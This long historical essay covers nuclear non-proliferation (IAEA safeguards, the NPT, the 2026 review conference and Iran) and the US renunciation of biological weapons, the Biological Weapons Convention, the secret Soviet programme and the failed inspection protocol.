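Iraq belonged to the NPT from the start. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, and Iraq then worked on enriching uranium in secret. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared buildings at the same site about twice a year and found the nuclear material there in order.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council let inspectors go wherever they wanted in Iraq. They discovered a large enrichment programme, some of it in buildings they had never entered at a site they had already been visiting. One method used giant electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had, and Western experts had assumed that nobody would still use it. The inspectors' earlier reports had been correct, but only for material that Iraq had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also planned to remove highly enriched fuel from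 its safeguarded reactors between inspections and make a single bomb. The war interrupted this attempt. Inspections were six months apart, so inspectors might otherwise have noticed too late.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main response. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its enrichment research and any manufacture of centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. A government that cheats therefore has to hide a whole supply chain, not just one plant. But the protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have it in force, according to Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security and wrote a history of non-proliferation for the magazine Asterisk. Iran applied it for two short periods and stopped in 2021.

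### Forecasts of a crowded nuclear world

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A month earlier McNamara had given him a secret study naming eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel secretly built one in 1967. India tested one in 1974, a year after the period the study covered, and South Africa built its first around 1980. The other four never built any. After India's test the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. South Africa later gave up its weapons, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states.

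These forecasts overestimated how many governments would be determined to build a bomb, whereas the CIA's estimate of the first Soviet test had underestimated how fast a determined government could build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to build nuclear weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb project, was arguably already an exception.

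The forecasts described what might happen if nobody intervened, and they helped persuade the superpowers to intervene, so it would be unfair to judge them simply as failures. Serious negotiations on the NPT began two years after Kennedy's warning.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

Technical difficulty is a weak explanation for why so few countries have nuclear weapons. North Korea and Pakistan built them despite being poor, while about two dozen countries that probably could build them have not. The difficulty mainly slows a country down, which gives other governments time to react.

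The Asterisk essay argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them. South Africa is the best evidence for this, because it went furthest before giving them up. It enriched its own uranium and built six bombs, largely out of fear of Soviet-backed forces in the region. Cuba agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the following year a new president, F. W. de Klerk, decided to dismantle the weapons. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after the weapons were gone, so the treaty can't have caused the disarmament. But joining did help the government prove it had disarmed, because IAEA inspectors could check the old production records.

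But how much a government wants a bomb depends partly on what other governments do. The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia, which reduced their need for a bomb, and it could threaten to withdraw that protection. Taiwan began weapons work in the late 1960s and South Korea in the 1970s, and both stopped under American pressure. The Soviet Union kept its own allies from building bombs.

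This method works poorly on countries without a protector. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, saw China test a bomb two years later, and had no nuclear ally. North Korea could no longer rely on Moscow after the Cold War. It had joined the NPT in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found that their samples did not match its account of its plutonium. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993, suspended that decision, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions made the country poorer but did not persuade its government to give up nuclear weapons.

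When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads, although Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukraine gave up the warheads, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders but did not commit to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The common view that Ukraine should have kept the warheads is doubtful, because it would have had to gain control of them and maintain them while losing Western help it badly needed. Still, any government now offered similar promises in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons has good reason to discount them.

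The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the hardest to isolate, because countries that didn't want nuclear weapons had little reason not to join. Of its 191 members, 186 joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, but they can't all be counted as successes. The treaty also did little at first to restrain the most worrying countries, since Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all initially stayed out. Its most useful effects were probably indirect. It let neighbours check that none of them was building weapons, which made it safer for each to hold back. It also gave exporters a basis for controlling sales, and after India's test they agreed on a list of equipment to sell only under safeguards.

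Most likely, the great majority of countries never seriously wanted a bomb, and security guarantees and pressure stopped most of the dozen or so that came close. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made it less likely that either group would reconsider. If so, the number of nuclear states could stay low for a long time and still rise quickly if several governments lost confidence in their allies at once.

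### The charge of inequality

India's government has long objected that the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they tested them before an arbitrary date, and forbids them to everyone else. Many members make a milder complaint, that they have kept their commitments and the five have not. The non-nuclear states accept inspections and a clear prohibition, while the nuclear states promise only to negotiate on disarmament. The non-nuclear states also gave up the threat of letting the treaty lapse when they agreed to extend it indefinitely in 1995. In 2008 the main exporters exempted India from their rule against nuclear sales to countries without full safeguards, so a country that had refused to join got much of what members had received for giving up nuclear weapons.

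Defenders of the NPT reply that the treaty also benefits its non-nuclear members. Egypt or Brazil benefits when its neighbours have no bomb, whatever the United States does. The treaty also didn't create the five nuclear states' arsenals, and scrapping it would probably lead to more arsenals. These are good reasons for countries to remain members, but they don't answer the complaint about Article VI. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, put that complaint to the nuclear states in May 2026, telling them it was simply wrong to expect others to keep their obligations if they neglected their own (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

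### The 2026 review conference

Nakamitsu was speaking after the failure of the NPT's eleventh review conference. The treaty's members meet roughly every five years to assess it and try to agree on a final document, which requires consensus. On 22 May, after four weeks in New York, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put his draft to a decision. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed, though he thinks this one came remarkably close to agreement.

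The immediate cause of the 2026 NPT Review Conference's failure to reach agreement was a sentence stating that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the American delegation insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that this repeated what happened in 2015 and 2022, when a single regional issue also blocked agreement. Chatham House (2026), in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, also blames the five nuclear states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

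Goodman seems right about what blocked the document, since the United States was ready to accept the rest of the text, though partly because the text had become so weak. The five nuclear states, which agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific commitments. The text no longer included earlier wording on a successor to New START and on never using nuclear weapons first, or the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

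The conference's failure to agree on a document does not change anyone's legal obligations, and states often did little to carry out the disarmament steps agreed at earlier conferences. Whether members stay in the treaty and accept inspection is a better measure of its condition, so Iran matters more than the missing document.

### The war on Iran

Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. The IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms. At 60 percent, this would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

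Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from 28 February 2026, during talks on its nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or told them what happened to the uranium. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for about seventeen months. They also do not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day the bombing began. The attacks probably made it much harder for Iran to enrich more uranium, but left inspectors unable to tell whether it was doing so.

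Iran says inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Iran may be hiding something, but it does face a trade-off between transparency and security, because leaked inspection reports could show its enemies where to bomb.

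The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely.

The war may also have changed what Iran's leaders want. In 2024 the former foreign minister Kamal Kharrazi said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb but would change its doctrine if its existence were threatened, according to the Stimson Center's *Iranians Debate Whether It's Time to Develop Nuclear Weapons*. After the 2026 attacks, sources quoted by The Jerusalem Post still knew of no decision to build one, though serious figures in the establishment were questioning the existing policy. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that a member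 of parliament introduced a bill to leave the treaty shortly before the review conference. By late November several such bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, an Iranian legislator said in RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026). Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that threatening to leave is more useful to Tehran than leaving, which other governments would see as a step towards a bomb and might answer with more attacks.

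## The renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 to 1975

In November 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, which it had been developing for a quarter of a century, without asking any other country to do the same. Most countries that renounced nuclear weapons, by contrast, had never built any. The US decision helped produce the first treaty banning a whole class of weapons.

### The American programme in 1969

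The US Army began work on biological weapons during the Second World War. By 1969 it had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and agents meant to kill people, make them ill for several days or destroy crops. Researchers had exposed vaccinated volunteers to infectious agents and released supposedly harmless stand-ins for such agents in the New York subway.

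The programme was small by military standards. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Nixon that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year and that research, development and testing made up 80 percent of the programme. According to the minutes in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), he also said that the stockpiles came to pounds, not tons. That was true of anthrax, since the Army had 220 pounds, but the National Security Council staff noted that replacing decayed wheat rust, a crop disease, could take 16 tons a year. By comparison, the US chemical arsenal held about 30,000 tons.

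### Laird's review

Several accidents and disputes had made these programmes unpopular, though all of the incidents involved chemicals. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial. In 1969 the public learned that the Army planned to send old chemical weapons across the country by train and dump them in the Atlantic. It also learned that year that a nerve agent leak on Okinawa had made more than twenty Americans ill. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

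Melvin Laird, the defence secretary and a former congressman, expected the criticism to grow. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger for a review of chemical and biological weapons, and Kissinger ordered one on 28 May. Laird wanted to keep chemical weapons, which he thought the country needed to deter a Soviet chemical attack. He believed that the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, encouraged opponents of one to oppose the other. But his own department was slow to contribute to the review. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists two September memos about the delay, after which Kissinger extended the deadline to October.

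Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had known Kissinger there, had campaigned against biological weapons for several years. Wampler (2001) writes in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* that Meselson gave Kissinger studies showing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited uses. He apparently also sent Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, a new thriller about a deadly microbe, since the Meselson CBW Archive lists a letter from Kissinger thanking him for a copy. Nixon's science advisers had recommended over the summer that the United States give up all offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, repeated this advice to Kissinger in October.

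By the time the National Security Council met on 18 November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to restrict the programme to defensive research. Their chairman, General Wheeler, argued for keeping the stocks and the production plant at Pine Bluff, because they cost little, helped to deter an attack and would be hard to replace. If the plant stayed open, it could start production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. He also pointed out that it was hard to verify what an enemy had. Later in the meeting he conceded that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal programme directed at defence.

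On 25 November Nixon announced at the White House that the United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, even in retaliation. He also renounced the first use of incapacitating chemicals, as earlier governments had done with lethal ones, but kept the chemical arsenal. To carry out the announcement, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told the Pentagon to recommend how to dispose of the biological stocks. It also dropped the term CBW (chemical and biological warfare), as Laird had wanted. It limited biological work to defence, but allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of agents where this was necessary to decide what defences the country needed. The exception was reasonable, since nobody can test a vaccine or a detector without knowing which agent it is meant for. But it also made it hard for a foreign government to tell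 American defensive research from preparation for an attack.

### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Most of the argument in the documents consists of doubts about the weapons' military usefulness. The National Security Council staff agreed that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could confidently predict the effects or confine them to the target. The weapons were also slow. DuBridge told the meeting that an attack might take two weeks to work, and a retaliatory attack another two. Agents meant only to incapacitate seemed more usable, and their supporters suggested that they might help with an amphibious landing. Kissinger replied that the existing ones were "lethal to anyone without two nurses". The staff thought such agents might help only if the United States used them first, against a poor country that had no defences and could not escalate.

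Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological arms, wrote in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Nixon ended the programme just as it finally reached fruition. This does not contradict the staff's analysis. The weapons could probably have caused mass illness over a large area, but American planners had no war in which they wanted to do that.

Nuclear weapons were the other main reason. With them, the United States could already destroy any country that attacked it, faster and more predictably than with germs. Even Wheeler said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional or nuclear one, which undercut his case for keeping biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The threat was less useful against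 a secret attack, because the government might not know whom to punish, but a biological arsenal would have had the same problem.

Meselson worried that the United States was developing a cheap weapon that weaker states could copy. He later recalled that on a 1963 visit to Fort Detrick, his guide told him biological weapons would save money compared with nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because a country with an enormous lead in expensive weapons gains nothing by showing others how to cause similar destruction cheaply. His argument appealed to national interest, so officials could accept it without sharing his moral objections. But it is much less prominent in the official papers. The staff noted that the weapons were relatively inexpensive and that virtually any industrial country could make them, but the options paper sent to the National Security Council did not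 list proliferation among its arguments against a lethal biological arsenal.

Public pressure explains the timing better than any of these. Most of the military objections already applied ten years earlier, when the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, yet the programme continued. In 1969 officials had to defend it. Laird told Kissinger that biological research could win support but that "biological warfare cannot be supported by anyone", and the staff judged that a full capability would do unacceptable political damage. Tucker and Erin Mahan, who wrote the main case study of the decision in 2009, also emphasise Nixon's wish for a popular arms control success during the protests against the Vietnam War. H.R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, wrote in his diary that Nixon wanted his staff told that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this.

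### The argument over toxins

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. Toxins don't multiply or spread from person to person, so they act like chemical weapons, but the Army made its toxins biologically. Its stocks included 23,000 cartridges filled with botulinum toxin. Within weeks, newspapers reported a dispute over whether Nixon had renounced toxins.

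When officials met on 29 January 1970, Kissinger had to ask what a toxin was, how it differed from nerve gas, and what counted as a disease. They discussed keeping all toxin weapons, keeping only those that chemists could synthesise without bacteria, or restricting work to defence. The second option would have put identical substances in different legal categories depending on how they were made. DuBridge's office thought gas masks gave good protection against toxins. Kissinger reasoned that toxins would be a poor weapon because the United States had renounced first use and would be retaliating against an enemy who already had masks.

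He also asked whether another country could tell a purely defensive toxin programme from a full one. Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, answered that it could not without fairly full inspection. A representative of DuBridge's office thought the absence of equipment such as spray tanks might be visible, but agreed that the distinction would be hard to see.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to make toxins by either method, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted to go on studying chemical production. On 14 February Nixon overruled both and extended the renunciation to all toxins, however they were made. Meselson had written a paper on toxins in January 1970, but the officials' own discussion had already exposed the weaknesses of the other options, and an exception for toxins would have spoiled the favourable publicity from November. The introduction to Statecraft's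 interview with Meselson, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, therefore gives him too much credit when it says that Nixon extended the renunciation because of him.

The Pentagon planned to halve its biological research budget, from about $20 million a year to $10 million. Over the next three years the Army destroyed its stocks, and the plant at Pine Bluff became a civilian centre for research on poisons. In 1975 a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies found that the CIA had kept some toxins and 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. The quantity was tiny compared with the old arsenal, but the public learned of it only through the Senate investigation, more than five years after Nixon had ordered everything destroyed.

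### Britain's proposal and the Soviet change of mind

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Many members had reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the United States had signed but not ratified it. In August 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons at the disarmament conference in Geneva. A joint ban might take many years because armies had used gas on a large scale and several still wanted it as a deterrent, whereas hardly any government relied on biological weapons. Britain presented a draft treaty in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles in November.

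The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected to treating biological and chemical weapons separately. They feared that a ban on biological weapons alone would make chemical ones look more acceptable and remove the pressure to negotiate about them. This fear was reasonable, since Laird wanted to separate the two partly to keep American chemical weapons.

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and offered its own draft treaty. Its reasons are still unclear. Relations with Washington were improving, and the Americans clearly would not give up chemical weapons soon. The Soviet government may also have expected to ignore the treaty, since it went on to expand its biological programme in secret. In August the two superpowers presented identical texts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature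 on 10 April 1972.

The superpowers' version was weaker than Britain's. The British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints of biological weapons use without waiting for a Security Council vote. The British had also wanted to ban research aimed at producing weapons, but neither provision survived.

### What the convention requires

| Article | Main provision |
|---|---|
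| I | Members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, or equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes |
| II | Members must destroy such items or convert them to peaceful use within nine months |
| III | Members may not transfer them to anyone or help anyone to acquire them |
| IV | Each member must enforce the ban on its own territory |
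| V | Members must consult one another about problems |
| VI | A member may complain to the Security Council, and all must cooperate with any investigation it starts |
| VII | Members must assist a victim if the Council decides that a violation has put it in danger |
| IX | Members must continue negotiating a ban on chemical weapons |
| X | Members may exchange materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and must help one another do so |

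Article I prohibits agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, whether a material is allowed depends on what it is for. A laboratory may therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would break the treaty if it grew tons of the same bacteria without any medical or defensive need.

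The general purpose test covers new agents automatically, which has become more valuable as biology has advanced. A list of banned germs would have been easier to apply, but it would have interfered with medicine, and anyone who found or made a new agent could have argued that the treaty did not cover it. Under the test, however, inspectors, if there were any, would have to judge a government's intentions. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had avoided this problem by banning unauthorised uranium mines outright, but nobody could ban the equipment and organisms that vaccine makers need.

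The complaint procedure in Article VI does little to help judge intentions, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation. Three of those members, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, were also the treaty's official sponsors. The procedure might work against a small country without a powerful ally, but it is unlikely to work against a permanent member.

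### Why the negotiators did without inspectors

Britain had argued from the beginning that nobody could verify a biological ban in the ordinary sense, and that governments had to either accept some risk or have no ban. There were too many ordinary laboratories where a state could hide a small programme, and the Soviet Union, which had refused even a few visits to earthquake zones in 1963, was very unlikely to admit inspectors.

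Nixon's decision made it easier for the United States to accept the risk that the Soviet Union would cheat on a treaty. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so a treaty would require it to give up almost nothing more militarily. It would be safer if the Soviet Union complied and in much the same position as without a treaty if the Soviet Union cheated, and it would still have its nuclear weapons. American officials also assumed that cheating would gain the Soviet Union little, because they had just concluded that biological weapons had little military value.

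This reasoning had two weaknesses. A treaty that nobody can check may create false confidence and so reduce spending on intelligence and defences. The Soviet military also might not share the American view of what the weapons were worth. In 1969 some American officials also warned that supporting the British draft could weaken their opposition to unverifiable terms in other agreements. But officials did not expect to rely heavily on the treaty, and an unverified promise seemed better than none for a weapon the United States had already abandoned.

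The United States took nearly three years to ratify the convention. State Department historians write that Nixon's renunciation was supposed to clear the way for the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, but senators objected to his insistence that the protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides in war. President Ford accepted limits on both, and in December 1974 the Senate approved the protocol and the convention together. The convention came into force on 26 March 1975.

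### A moral decision or a convenient one

Nixon presented the renunciation as a moral example. He warned that biological weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". He gave up more than he had to. He could have kept the incapacitating agents, which some officials considered more humane than bullets, kept a small stock for retaliation, or demanded a Soviet concession in return. He also refused the Joint Chiefs' request to keep the weapons.

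The private record looks much less idealistic. Hardly anyone at the November meeting argued that biological weapons were wrong, and much of the discussion was about publicity. Nixon kept a large stock of nerve agents, which also kill people horribly, because his advisers thought they were useful. He also insisted on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Moral objections don't easily explain why the government gave up biological weapons but kept these chemical ones.

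The sceptics are mostly right about why the government was willing to give up the weapons. If the generals had believed that biological weapons could win a war in Europe, Nixon would almost certainly have kept them. But low military value alone had not ended the programme in the previous 25 years, and the public's disgust made it an embarrassment that was no longer worth even $7 million a year. Officials did not have to share that disgust to act on it, but they couldn't confine it to biological weapons. Laird had hoped that giving those up would protect the chemical ones, but Mauroni complains that Congress kept treating the two together, which severely hampered the Pentagon's efforts to modernise its chemical arsenal.

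## The secret Soviet biological programme and a treaty without inspection, 1972 to 2026

The Soviet government was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it came into force. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Brezhnev's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the treaty. The programme had begun in 1928, and nobody outside Russia knows whether it ever completely stopped.

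### Biopreparat

In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, as cover for the expansion. Its institutes did research, development and production for the weapons programme. The ministries of agriculture and health ran other parts, and the defence ministry kept its own closed laboratories. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the history Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, gives their figure of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

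At least seven or eight of the facilities were factories held ready for a major war with the United States. Within a year of an order, they could together have started making thousands of tons of biological agents. This arrangement suited a government that wanted to cheat, because under the convention, whether equipment is legal depends on its purpose, and an idle factory that would make weapons in wartime looks much like one that would make vaccines.

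### Why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons

Many people in the programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation.

American intelligence had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

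Accounts differ on how much harm the deception did, even when they come from the same author. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the deception may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and scientists, and he noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. Those papers are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971, only months after the false messages ended. Both statements could be true if the deception affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it kept a programme.

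Fear of an American programme does not fully explain the Soviet one. Soviet delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. Soviet planners apparently saw a use for the weapons in a large land war, which American planners had not. Leitenberg also emphasises a small group of senior scientists, officers and arms industry officials who kept the programme going. Stalin had let Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, ruin a generation of Soviet biology, and promising new weapons was a good way for the scientists to get money to catch up.

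Meselson was also right to fear that others would copy American work. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme, and that the Pentagon had been careless about what it published.

### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies believed the victims had inhaled spores that escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

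Both explanations were possible, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from meat. The United States raised the matter publicly in March 1980, and the Soviet government repeated its account. Some outside scientists doubted the American case, which relied heavily on émigrés' reports that disagreed about how many people had died. Meselson thought the Soviet account plausible in the 1980s.

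Bad meat would have sickened people who shopped at the same places or ate together, whereas a cloud of spores would have sickened people who were in its path when it passed. But nobody could check which pattern fit the cases while the Soviet government controlled the medical records and kept foreign investigators away.

Meselson finally took a team to the city in 1992. Its members went door to door asking families about the dead. He had not known whether people would throw them out, but "everybody gave them tea and cake", he told Brickley in *Matthew Meselson*. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) used maps to show that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line. The zone ran parallel to a northerly wind that had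 blown shortly before the outbreak. Some victims were reservists who had come into the zone only for a course that began on 2 April, which helped the team identify that day as the date of the leak.

Meselson called this "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. It was strong evidence of where the spores came from, but it did not by itself prove a violation, because the laboratory might have been doing permitted defensive work. A foreign government with the same map in 1979 would still have needed to find out what the laboratory was doing.

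Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In May 1992, days before Meselson flew to Moscow, Yeltsin said publicly that the military's work had caused it. The admission came thirteen years after the deaths, and only after a change of government. Alibekov later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He thought that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city. That number is a guess, but the death toll clearly depended on the wind.

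### Defectors and the trilateral visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists says he described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Satellite images had allowed a fairly good count of Soviet missile silos, but they could not show what happened inside a research institute.

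British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, rather than taking it to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents show conclusively that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme while he was denying it. His generals also lied to him about it. The Western governments needed his cooperation on German reunification and much else, which limited how hard they would push.

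Gorbachev agreed to visits. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) is an account by a British microbiologist who took part in all of them. In January 1991 a joint team went to four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had known well. The long negotiations over access had given the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials closed off laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At another, technical staff said they were studying smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them.

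A Soviet team visited four American sites in December 1991 and found rusting equipment from before 1969. The team officially concluded that the United States was keeping a programme in reserve. Alibekov, a member of the team, later wrote that the trip had convinced him of the opposite. Visiting a rival's sites could therefore correct a false belief about the rival, though Alibekov's superiors did not want to hear his conclusion.

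After defectors provided more information, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a joint statement in September 1992. Russia declared that it had ended offensive research and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The three governments also planned six working groups, on subjects such as converting old facilities and disclosing past programmes, but only the visits took place.

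British and American teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including one they had already seen in 1991. At three of them they saw signs of a weapons programme after 1975, including large production plants in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. The teams were entitled to only four sites, so disputes over where a site ended affected how much they could see. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, and Russian officials would let the teams visit those only if they gave up another visit.

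Russia had also insisted on visits in return, and chose two properties of the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it let the Russians in. The British company Evans Medical had much less trouble. With government advisers present, it showed its visitors what they asked to see and satisfied them that it had done nothing prohibited.

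The talks then stalled over the Russian defence ministry's laboratories. Leitenberg writes that Russia had agreed in the 1992 statement to allow access to them, but no visit ever took place. In April 1994 the United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their old programmes, and Russia gave none in return. Its presentation that October fell well short of what the two countries expected. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. Kelly agrees that Russia was unwilling to be open, but adds that Western leaders lost interest because other disputes with Moscow looked easier to settle. The last document in the process was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the United States did not answer.

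The visits confirmed most of what Pasechnik had said but produced no single piece of conclusive evidence. They worked as well as they did because defectors had told the teams where to go and which explanations were false.

### The inspection protocol

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. Each year, every member would have had to declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-containment laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have checked the declarations, partly through short visits to randomly chosen sites. It could also have investigated a suspicious outbreak or a facility where another member alleged a violation.

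The random visits were especially controversial. Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, defended such visits, which require no accusation. An investigation that begins with an accusation is a hostile act, so governments may rarely ask for one. But the random visits in the final draft were weak, because the visitors would have given two weeks' notice and the host would have decided how much they saw.

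The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would endanger biodefence secrets and the commercial secrets of American companies. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, called such arrangements "flawed" and said they would increase the danger of biological warfare. That December, less than two hours before the end of a review conference, the American delegation proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and the conference had to adjourn for almost a year.

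There were good reasons to think the protocol would create false confidence. Biopreparat officials had obstructed and lied to visitors who had far better information than inspectors on random visits would have had, and those visitors left without conclusive proof. False alarms would also have been a problem. If one of 500 declared sites hid weapons work, and inspectors became suspicious at 90 percent of guilty sites and 5 percent of innocent ones, visiting all 500 would lead them to suspect about 26 sites, of which 25 would be innocent. Kelly, who wanted inspections, admitted that no procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up its weapons.

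The argument about commercial secrets was weaker. Kelly thought the visits had been uncomfortable for companies but were unlikely to damage them, though he believed that Pfizer's reaction and the drug industry's later opposition contributed to the American rejection. Not all industry specialists opposed monitoring, and some advised CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, on how to strengthen controls on biological weapons. Biodefence secrets probably mattered more. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American defensive projects that came close to the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations.

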